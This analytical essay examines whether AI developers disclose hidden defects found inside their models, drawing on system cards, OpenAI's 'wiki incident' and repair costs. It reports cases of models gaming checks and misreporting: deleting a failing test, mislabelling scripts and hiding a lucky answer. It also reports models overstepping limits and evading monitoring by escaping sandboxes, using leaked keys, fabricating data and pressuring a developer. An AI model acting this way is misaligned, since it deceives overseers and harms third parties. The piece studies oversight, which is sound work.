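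Both figures are uncertain. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the 8 percent may come from the intervention. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently outside it, so the 0 percent may not hold there. A developer that discarded the 8 percent as uncertain would therefore also have to stop advertising the 0 percent. Anthropic's researchers did question a result that made their model look good.

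Outsiders can apply the same standard. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and largely agreed with it, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested may have made the reassuring results less reliable. METR also pointed to some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

If anything, reassuring findings need stronger evidence than reports of defects, because interpretability tools can easily miss a defect. A developer is applying its doubts selectively if it writes "our tools found no sign of deception" in a system card but leaves out a possible bias because it considers the same tools unreliable.

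A developer that retrained a model because of a finding can't easily argue that the finding was too weak to mention. Doubt is also a poor excuse if the developer could have settled the question in an afternoon, for example by testing the model on sentences about male nurses, and didn't. Some doubts do take a lot of work to resolve, and a developer that has tried and failed can show its attempts.

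Outsiders can see the reassuring findings that a developer publishes, but usually not the worrying ones it drops. An evaluator with access to the company's records could take all the findings from one audit and count how many checks the developer ran on each before publishing or dropping it. If the developer published reassuring findings after one check but still called worrying ones "preliminary" after five, its doubt about the worrying ones was probably motivated by self-interest.

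## What developers have published and what they have kept back

Some worrying findings about models' internals reach the public, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed ones. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026, has more than 30 pages on what researchers found inside the model.

Anthropic restricted access to this model because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company had never before published a system card for a model it was keeping off the market, and bad news about this one put fewer sales at risk than bad news about an ordinary product would have.

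### Test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's automated audits of its models, another AI system plays the user in invented scenarios. For this analysis, researchers removed the scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied an activation verbalizer at the start of each model turn, where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply, and checked whether the resulting description mentioned a test.

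The researchers found no sign of test awareness in the activations or the text on 83.0 percent of turns. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6 percent showed awareness, and in most of those the model's text did not mention it.

How common this looks depends on what one counts:

| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Turns in audits | 7.6 percent, plus 9.4 percent ambiguous |
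| Separate conversations in audits | 28.7 percent, counting only unverbalized awareness |
| Whole audits, which can contain several conversations | More than half |
| Turns in Anthropic's own coding work | About 0.3 percent (7 of about 2,700) |

A whole conversation counts if it contains even one suspicious turn, so the share rises with the length of the text. Some audits also end with a "debrief" that discusses testing more openly, which may inflate the figure for whole audits. Even so, a reader who saw only the 7.6 percent figure would underestimate how much of the audit evidence could have been affected by test awareness.

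The coding figure comes from 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for ordinary work, and is a check that the verbalizer doesn't report suspicion of a test regardless of the transcript. The check is imperfect because, as Anthropic points out, the audits involve much higher stakes than most coding does, and the model might mistake real conversations for tests more often when the stakes are high.

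In several of the published examples, the model behaved well. It refused to help a simulated user buy weapons-grade uranium, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation. In another scenario, it noticed hints that a credit union's customer might be suicidal and offered crisis resources. The verbalizer described both exchanges as safety tests. Someone who read only the transcripts would have been reassured and had no reason to ask whether the model would act the same way with a real customer.

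Anthropic tried to answer that question by steering an earlier version of the model. Researchers weakened its internal representations of being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when nobody is watching. For comparison, they also weakened representations that should not matter, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

Misaligned behavior became moderately more common, mostly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often. The meaningless comparisons had weaker effects or none distinguishable from chance. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. So in that early version, some of the good behavior seen in audits depended on representations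 related to testing, although the effect was not dramatic.

The measurements depend heavily on the verbalizer, which Anthropic warns can invent details. The company regards repeated mentions of a concept, especially at several points in a text, as solid evidence that the concept is present. Repetition helps against random errors, but a verbalizer that tended to describe any odd prompt as a test would make the same mistake at every point. Anthropic also built a separate probe for test awareness and found it noisy and only weakly in agreement with the verbalizer.

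### Cases from training and internal use

Anthropic also searched transcripts from the model's training. Researchers chose concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behavior and distress, and found sparse autoencoder features for each. When a feature was more active in a transcript than in about 99 percent of a comparison set, an automated filter grouped the transcript with similar ones. People then read the most worrying groups.

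One flagged transcript contains a clear example of a hidden defect. The model had to delete files as part of a change, but a bug in the training setup had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, a valid solution that anyone grading the result would have passed. While the model was considering this, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as wrong.

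In another case, the instructions told the model not to use macros or scripts. It used macros anyway and added a label to its script saying it had used none. The model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer described the label as a trick and a signal to possible checkers. A careful reader of the script could have spotted the false label, though only the activations suggested that it was meant to fool a checker.

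In a third transcript, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported that all five targets passed, without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader for about 10 percent of the words and word fragments in the transcript. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for thinking about a grader.

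Anthropic trusted the verbalizer's output over the autoencoder's because the grader appeared in it so often and because the autoencoder might be too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, though a developer that wanted to drop the finding could have cited the disagreement between the two tools as a reason. Anthropic also said it had not tested whether awareness of a grader changed the model's behavior in either case.

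The tools could also produce evidence in the model's favor. In one internal session, the model had instructions not to read the database records that held the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model then submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. None of the worrying features was active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident and only the cover-up was deliberate.

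Anthropic found this kind of cover-up in only a few transcripts, all from early versions of the model, and had not seen it in the final version. It ran the internal analyses on a variety of early versions too, so customers learned more about how the model had developed than about the version they would use.

Readers can't calculate how often the behavior in the flagged training transcripts occurred, because Anthropic presents the transcripts as a few examples "out of many more". The company says it sometimes fixed training problems that the search revealed, but it doesn't list which ones.

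Anthropic also chooses which concepts to name, and its choices reflect what safety researchers worry about, such as cheating, deception and awareness of tests. Its tests for social and political bias, in an appendix, relied on the model's answers. A company using the model to screen job applicants would learn almost nothing about whether the model relies on an applicant's sex, though it would learn much about whether the model recognizes a test.

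### Before and after Mythos Preview

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had said the company was experimenting with interpretability in its alignment assessment. It included case studies of the model misreporting tool results and suspecting during training that it was being tested, and an estimate of the model's unspoken awareness of being evaluated.

A better test of Anthropic's candor came in June, when it put a comparable model on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one underlying model, of which Fable 5 is the public version and has extra safeguards. Anthropic could now lose ordinary customers over its disclosures, but it still reported in the summary that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The model's internals indicated it was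 aware at the time that these actions were out of bounds. Anthropic also reported that the model often recognized tests or reasoned about being graded, and did not always say so.

The June card also examined whether awareness of a grader affects behavior, a question the April card had left open. Steering against this awareness changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Grader awareness had increased during training, though it was lower in real use.

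Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Mythos 5.2 gave outsiders even more reason to want findings about model internals because, as Lindsey reported in December, it can do much more of its reasoning without writing it out.

So a developer can repeatedly disclose hidden defects in a product it is selling. This counts against the claim that developers never disclose them unless a rule requires it. But Anthropic selected these findings, and they concern models it describes as well aligned overall. It called Mythos Preview the "best-aligned" model it had trained. A worrying finding does a developer much less harm when it comes with a reassuring conclusion, and we can't tell from the cards what Anthropic would publish if the conclusion were bad.

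### What other developers publish

OpenAI has relied more on reading what its models write while they reason. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it was taking seriously the signs that this reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, and that developers also need other ways to audit a model. With that statement, OpenAI frankly admitted the limits of its main method but disclosed no finding about what goes on inside Astra.

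In 2025, OpenAI published research showing that training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area could make it misbehave more widely. The researchers traced much of the effect to a "misaligned persona" feature inside the model. They had caused the flaw themselves to study it, so publishing it revealed little about the product OpenAI was selling.

Google DeepMind has released sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, which allowed outsiders such as Tiwari and colleagues to study Gemma-2-9B. Its researchers have also described probes that monitor Gemini's activations to detect dangerous requests from users rather than flaws in the model.

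xAI's 2025 model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 reported how often the models gave dishonest or sycophantic answers. Testers can measure both from outputs alone.

Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have instead released the weights of many of their models. Their reports focus on training methods and test scores, but anyone with enough computing power can examine the models' internals. Villuri and colleagues showed, without needing Alibaba's cooperation, that Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to every logic problem. Developers that release weights can still withhold their own findings, but they can't stop others from finding the same flaws. Independent checks become harder as models grow, because few outsiders can afford to run the largest ones, let alone train a verbalizer for them.

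If a system card reports no findings about internals, the developer may have found nothing, found something and left it out, or never looked. This is the ambiguity in Dye's model, and it applies to nearly every developer except Anthropic, which at least describes some of its searches.

### How open the industry is in general

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers lead, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models and practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people used their models.

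The researchers changed some of the questions between editions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much any one company's openness declined. The index also mostly covers how companies build and distribute models, and it doesn't measure whether they publish the defects they find.

It is still informative, because it covers things the company certainly knows. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same edition, scores OpenAI 0 for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data and 0 for disclosing what it paid for them. OpenAI knows whom it pays, so it lacks the protection that silent sellers have in Dye's model, where buyers can't be sure the seller has the information. OpenAI could have stated the answers in a few minutes but did not. Unraveling has evidently failed even in this easier case. Revealing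 the terms of such deals could help competitors or weaken OpenAI's position in negotiations, and a low score seems to do it less harm.

Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that companies in this position avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. A developer that thinks this way might publish only about as much on hidden defects as its closest rivals do.

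### The wiki incident

The best recent evidence that a developer knew something and kept quiet is what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident". It concerns how OpenAI's AI agents behaved, not what researchers saw in their activations, but it is the closest example available because outsiders know of no comparable secret finding about a model's internals.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a report on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published the report on September 4, 2026. They had found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on the wiki and about 1,000 more on other sites. The agents were working on timed tasks that required looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and sources with one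 another. They posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher".

The researchers reconstructed the history from the wiki's edit records. The first successful post was on May 24. In June a moderator noticed the traffic and began deleting pages. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco browsed the wiki as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. This is strong circumstantial evidence that someone at OpenAI knew by then, about eleven weeks before the report, though it can't show how senior that person was.

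OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on Saturday, September 5. According to *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’ and need for more transparency*, a Reuters story (Satter, 2026), OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with another crisis. In that crisis, in July, OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation of the wiki incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

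OpenAI explained that it had long treated misaligned behavior as a research question, to be written up in publications such as system cards. It thought the wiki posts were another instance of behavior it had already described in its research on coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6. The Hugging Face break-in was a security incident, so the company followed its usual procedure for those and told the public the next day.

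This explanation is plausible but discouraging for anyone who hopes to hear about hidden defects. If OpenAI disclosed the break-in within a day but left the wiki for months, how a company classifies a problem can determine whether anyone feels obliged to report it. An interpretability finding almost always starts as a research result, with no obvious victim and no visible failure, so a company that classifies problems this way would group it with the wiki posts. The Next Web notes that even the European code of practice OpenAI signed doesn't clearly cover a case like the wiki.

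In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a harsher view, arguing that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face break-in and made a very bad decision in not disclosing it. He adds that OpenAI left the incident out of what two outside groups, METR and Redwood, could investigate. If so, this is a warning for anyone who relies on outside evaluators, because even an honest and competent one can miss whatever the developer puts outside its remit. Mowshowitz concludes that companies should have to report such events.

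But Mowshowitz had praised OpenAI earlier in the summer for a candid report, published in July, on an internal model that had misbehaved so seriously that the company took it offline to build better safeguards. He says OpenAI didn't post the report on its official account because it feared that people would see it as hype. OpenAI thus published one embarrassing case and withheld another within a few months.

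In the earlier calculation about silence, the risk to a silent developer was the chance that outsiders would find both the flaw and evidence that the developer already knew about it. Both happened to OpenAI. The agents had left thousands of posts on public websites, and *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that outside researchers found them by searching the open web. The wiki had also logged the visits from OpenAI's network. A direction in a model's activations leaves neither kind of trace, so a developer that kept quiet about one would face a much smaller risk, unless an employee talked.

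### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16, eleven days after confirming the incident, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six more cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra added instructions to its own working summaries, some of which told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
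- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- An internal model found a leaked access key on a public site and used it while looking for earnings figures. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.
- On two occasions, models uploaded data to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.
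- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to the public internet, despite instructions to use only local files.

Researchers could have found all six by reading what the models wrote and did. Several are still close to hidden defects. For example, a user who received a neat table of earnings figures could not have known that the model had invented them.

OpenAI said it had observed these behaviors in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date one of the uploads to October, nearly a year before the disclosure. Both accounts can be correct if OpenAI noticed the upload long after it happened.

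Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI promises to publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI may publish a first notice before they finish. It may delay the details because of security concerns, legal duties or the need to let others fix a problem first. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

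Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard. Chen hoped the company's reports would help shape standards and regulation. OpenAI also says the framework favors disclosure even when a case's importance is unclear, which directly counters the argument that uncertain findings should stay private.

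The framework improves on having no deadlines, but it might not have changed the outcome of the case that prompted it. Complex cases that involve third parties generally go on the slowest track, and the wiki belonged to a third party. Appeals also stay inside the company, and the leaders who would hear them are the ones who, according to Reuters, kept the wiki incident quiet. Nobody outside OpenAI will see the cases it reviews and decides not to publish.

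It is also unclear how the framework would apply to a finding with no visible misbehavior. An employee could presumably flag a probe result suggesting that a model was relying on applicants' sex. But the first six reports set the precedent, and in each of them a model did something a reader could recognize as wrong.

The timing supports the idea that exposure, or the threat of it, prompts disclosure. OpenAI published six cases within two weeks of losing control of one. It had good reason to expect reporters to keep looking, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, was already describing renewed questions about the company's transparency. Anthropic's behavior that summer also fits. On July 30, after the Hugging Face break-in had become public, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations'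 systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It is hard to tell from outside whether the news about its rival prompted the search or merely coincided with it. Anthropic had begun to disclose unauthorized access months before investors read about it in the company's October prospectus.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic hold back

Company policy also keeps some research unpublished. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. The researchers who spoke to the newspaper attributed the change mainly to competition, because rivals had built successful products on ideas Google had published.

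For hidden defects, Google DeepMind's reported wariness of papers that make Gemini look bad matters more than an embargo, because an embargo only delays a paper, while a finding that embarrasses the company may never be published. One former employee described a blocked paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google DeepMind allegedly feared that the paper would look like a hostile act. A person close to Google DeepMind replied that it doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaw. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people and are more than a year old.

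Anthropic's most visible omission dates from November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared with most of the evidence that METR considered most informative redacted. Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had examined internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

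Readers therefore have METR's conclusion and its assurance that strong evidence supports it, but can't check the reasoning. METR's access still helped them, because in a separate review it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which no outsider could have established from public documents.

Anthropic had removed nothing from METR's review of its report on misalignment, although it could have. The difference between the two reviews is close to what Ding's model predicts, because evidence about the speed of research can spur or help rivals, while most evidence about a defect does neither. But two reviews of one company are very little evidence, and the stated reason is also convenient for Anthropic, because faster AI research is a sensitive subject for a company that warns about its dangers.

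Readers of METR's assessment know that Anthropic redacted something, what it was about and why. When a developer leaves a finding out of its own system card, there is no redaction to show readers that something is missing.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate of withholding

Measuring how often developers withhold findings about hidden defects requires knowing how many findings they have made in total. Suppose one developer finds 12 defects and publishes all of them, while another finds 120 and publishes 12. Their system cards could look the same, even though the second developer withheld 90 percent of its findings.

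The known cases of developers staying silent are a poor sample, because they include only those where the information came out anyway. The wiki incident is known because the posts were public and the researchers were persistent. The published findings aren't representative either, because developers chose which ones to publish. Comparing the number of known cases of each kind would mainly measure how easily each kind comes to light.

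Evidence about how developers disclose behavioral findings does not apply directly to findings about internals. Findings about internals are easier to conceal, which suggests that developers withhold more of them. But they are also harder for journalists to turn into alarming headlines and more attractive to researchers as papers, so developers may instead withhold fewer. There is too little evidence to tell which effect is larger.

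An evaluator could estimate what share of its findings a developer publishes by checking a complete list of findings from one audit against the developer's publications. The evaluator would need to choose the audit, because the developer could otherwise offer one with nothing embarrassing in it. The evaluator would also need access to the original transcripts and test results, because the developer's own list can have gaps the developer doesn't know about.

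In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. These transcripts showed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of July, neither this incident nor OpenAI's wiki posts were public. Outsiders could not distinguish between the two cases, although Anthropic had disclosed nothing because it didn't know about the incident, while someone at OpenAI had apparently been reading the wiki since June.

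## What repairing a hidden defect costs in performance and time

When a developer publishes a flaw, customers ask why it hasn't fixed the problem. A developer that doesn't want to spend time on the repair or accept a loss in performance therefore has a reason not to publish the flaw.

### When a repair is worth its price

In the earlier example, reporting a defect cost the developer 20, and getting caught hiding it cost 100. Suppose the developer can also repair the defect for 30, counting delay and lost performance. Assume for now that the repair works and that nobody later holds the old flaw against the company.

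If the chance of discovery is 0.1, a developer that stays silent loses 10 on average, compared with 20 if it discloses the flaw and 30 if it repairs it. At 0.25, the average loss from silence rises to 25, so the developer does best to disclose the flaw and leave it in the model. Raising the chance of discovery further doesn't make repair more attractive, because disclosure still carries the smaller loss. Closer scrutiny from journalists or regulators could therefore lead a developer to disclose a flaw without fixing it.

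Repair can be the cheapest choice only if it costs less than 20 or the flaw hurts the developer in some other way. Let *h* be what the developer loses by leaving the flaw in the model, such as from failed projects and wasted computing time. Silence then costs 100*q* + *h*, where *q* is the chance of discovery, and disclosure without repair costs 20 + *h*. Repair is the cheapest choice when *h* is above 10 and 100*q* + *h* is above 30.

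| Choice | *q* = 0.1, *h* = 0 | *q* = 0.25, *h* = 0 | *q* = 0.1, *h* = 12 | *q* = 0.25, *h* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10 | 25 | 22 | 37 |
| Disclose without repair | 20 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Repair | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A defect that spoils the developer's own work has a large *h*. A bias against job applicants may have an *h* close to zero, because the applicants aren't the developer's customers and don't know about the bias.

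Pressure from customers can discourage disclosure. If customers who hear of a flaw always insist on a repair, the developer loses 20 + 30 = 50 by disclosing it, which is more than it loses by repairing the flaw quietly. The developer will say nothing if the chance of discovery is below 0.3 and repair the flaw quietly if the chance is higher. Either way, customers don't learn that the version they have been using was defective.

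Publishing a repaired flaw does a developer less harm, though, because it can report the repair as well. If publishing does 5 units of harm instead of 20, the developer gains by publishing as long as the chance that the flaw would otherwise come out is above 0.05. System cards would then disproportionately report flaws that developers had already fixed. That fits what the former OpenAI policy researcher said about papers that describe a problem without a solution, and Anthropic's report of cover-ups that it had seen only in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

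### What the price consists of

No developer has published a breakdown of the performance and time lost in repairing a defect that interpretability researchers found. The closest figures come from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had to respond after their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests.

Repairing a defect takes staff time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell.

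A developer may choose to monitor a model instead of repairing it, but then has to pay for the extra computing for as long as the model runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The first stage of the system reads the model's activations at every word or word fragment and passes anything suspicious to checks that use more computing power.

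Retraining costs more the later a developer finds the flaw, because the developer has to go back to a version from before the flaw appeared. Anthropic had to rewind part of Mythos's training because of an alignment mistake, according to Mowshowitz, who was citing the company's risk report. Retraining also delays the release, and a model that comes out two months late may face a stronger competitor.

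Another cost is lost performance, which depends on how one measures it. Equalizing the two hospital systems' pneumonia rates in the training data removed the pneumonia network's shortcut. This lowered its AUC by 0.16 on images from those systems but raised it by 0.09 on images from Indiana. A company that cares about its benchmark scores would see that repair as a loss, even though a hospital in Indiana would see it as an improvement.

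Keeping a model's reasoning monitorable can reduce its performance. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained on its monitor's verdicts was more capable early in training than one trained without them. Baker and colleagues still advised developers to avoid strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning so that people can keep monitoring it, and they called the resulting loss of performance a "monitorability tax".

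### A flaw that researchers could detect but not correct

A repair can also make a model worse at things it used to do well. In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues measured this in *Interpretability without actionability* on medical triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent attention. They gave two open models 400 cases, half written by a doctor and half taken from real Medicaid patients' messages with identifying details removed. Doctors judged that 144 of the cases involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide.

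Steerling-8B, a model that works partly through named medical concepts, caught 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65. Yet a probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, so the activations contained information about the hazards. The team then tried to correct the missed cases by changing the models' activations as they ran.

| What the team changed | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
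|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts related to the hazard | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features related to hazards | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| A direction separating caught from missed hazards, standard strength | Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same direction, ten times as strong | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. The sparse autoencoder had 3,695 features associated with hazards, but steering with the top 20 changed no outcomes. The best method corrected about a quarter of the misses and lost few correct detections. These counts leave out the 256 harmless cases, though, and a model pushed toward reporting hazards may also report them where there are none.

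The study probably overstates how much of the information encoded in the model was missing from its answers. The team scored the answers by keyword search, which missed some sensible advice, such as telling staff to contact the patient's doctor. With a better scoring method, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45 to 73 percent. The team also had to train its own sparse autoencoder on just these 400 cases, and a better one might have found more useful features.

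All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Retraining might have worked, but Basu and colleagues didn't test it. They showed that a developer can have an accurate internal signal of a model's errors and still have no easy way to correct them. They suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. The clinic would have to pay for that person's time, but the model would keep its correct detections.

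### Checking that a repair worked

Retraining has a different problem. Hochberg argues from a mathematical model that training against a detected flaw can remove the signal without removing the flaw. The mathematical model's conditions remain untested on the training of real language models, but the possibility means that a monitor no longer finding the flaw is weak evidence of repair. Someone has to check the repaired model with evidence that the developer didn't use to make the repair or to choose among repaired versions.

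The best evidence that a repair worked is usually how the model behaves on new tasks. Hochberg reanalyzed 266 published training runs in which researchers had penalized coding models, to varying degrees, for high scores on a deception probe. The final probe score was low in 119 runs, but in 75 of those, the share of programs that passed a visible test exceeded the share that passed all the tests by more than 10 percentage points. A second check, which ran the same text through the original model, ruled out many of the runs with large gaps, but about half of the 67 runs that remained still had one. Large gaps were less common at heavier penalties, so the penalties may well have helped, but a low probe score was still poor evidence that a model's programs worked.

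Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether an apparent improvement in model behavior is real. In August 2026 the institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had access to the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, and the disagreement is over whether this was due to improved training or to the models noticing that they were in a test, in which case the flaw may still be there.

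To settle such a question, an evaluator needs to examine the model before and after the repair. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's written report for their October review, although they expect different terms in future. A reviewer with only a report can judge whether the developer's argument for a repair makes sense, but not whether the repair worked.

### What a developer can disclose without a repair

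A developer that can't repair a flaw can still tell customers which versions have it, what kinds of input trigger it and how often, and what they can do in the meantime, such as having a person check certain cases. It can also list the repairs that failed, which would save other developers from trying them. If attackers could exploit the flaw, the developer may have to give the details only to those who need them.

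Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows how a developer can disclose visible behavior. It sorts the unintended actions into four groups, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and says these actions were much less serious than the summer's break-ins. Anthropic left out the affected organizations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved.

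Disclosure is also useful when a flaw in training makes other evidence less reliable. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 percent of Mythos's written reasoning to the system that assigns rewards in training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Undoing it would require repeating part of their training, but evaluators who know about it can at least rely less on these models' written reasoning.

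However, disclosing a flaw doesn't protect people from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to security failures and partly to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both flaws in system cards that the people who set up the tests could have read.

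### When safety outweighed the schedule

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold indefinitely. The company said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

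There was another reason besides the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI had committed in its own safety framework to pausing development at that level. A rule written in advance, even a voluntary one, may therefore have helped OpenAI put safety ahead of its schedule.

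OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a model in training that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. According to 北京商报, OpenAI decided to replace the affected training run with a new one that had more safety measures, even though the old run's rewards already penalized this kind of escape. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some of its advanced training by early September.

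All these pauses followed incidents or concerns about dangerous capabilities, and none followed an interpretability finding. OpenAI had kept the wiki incident quiet, but it could not hope to keep the break-in quiet for long once Hugging Face had announced it. The flaw was also hurting OpenAI directly, since its agents had taken over part of its own research systems. In the example's terms, *q* was close to 1 and *h* was large, which makes repair easily the best choice. A worrying probe result usually comes with a small *q* and a small *h*.

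Some observers therefore give OpenAI little credit. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the pause the act of a "rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest", because nobody wants to train models that hack their own containers. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves some credit for making a real sacrifice. Sam Altman said the slowdown would affect later releases and that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon, so the slowdown mostly affected products that customers weren't yet waiting for.

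OpenAI also had earlier opportunities to stop. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about related activity, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff who didn't interrupt an evaluation over visible misbehavior would probably not have interrupted it over an interpretability finding such as a direction in a model's activations.

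By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their companies would put the schedule first. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

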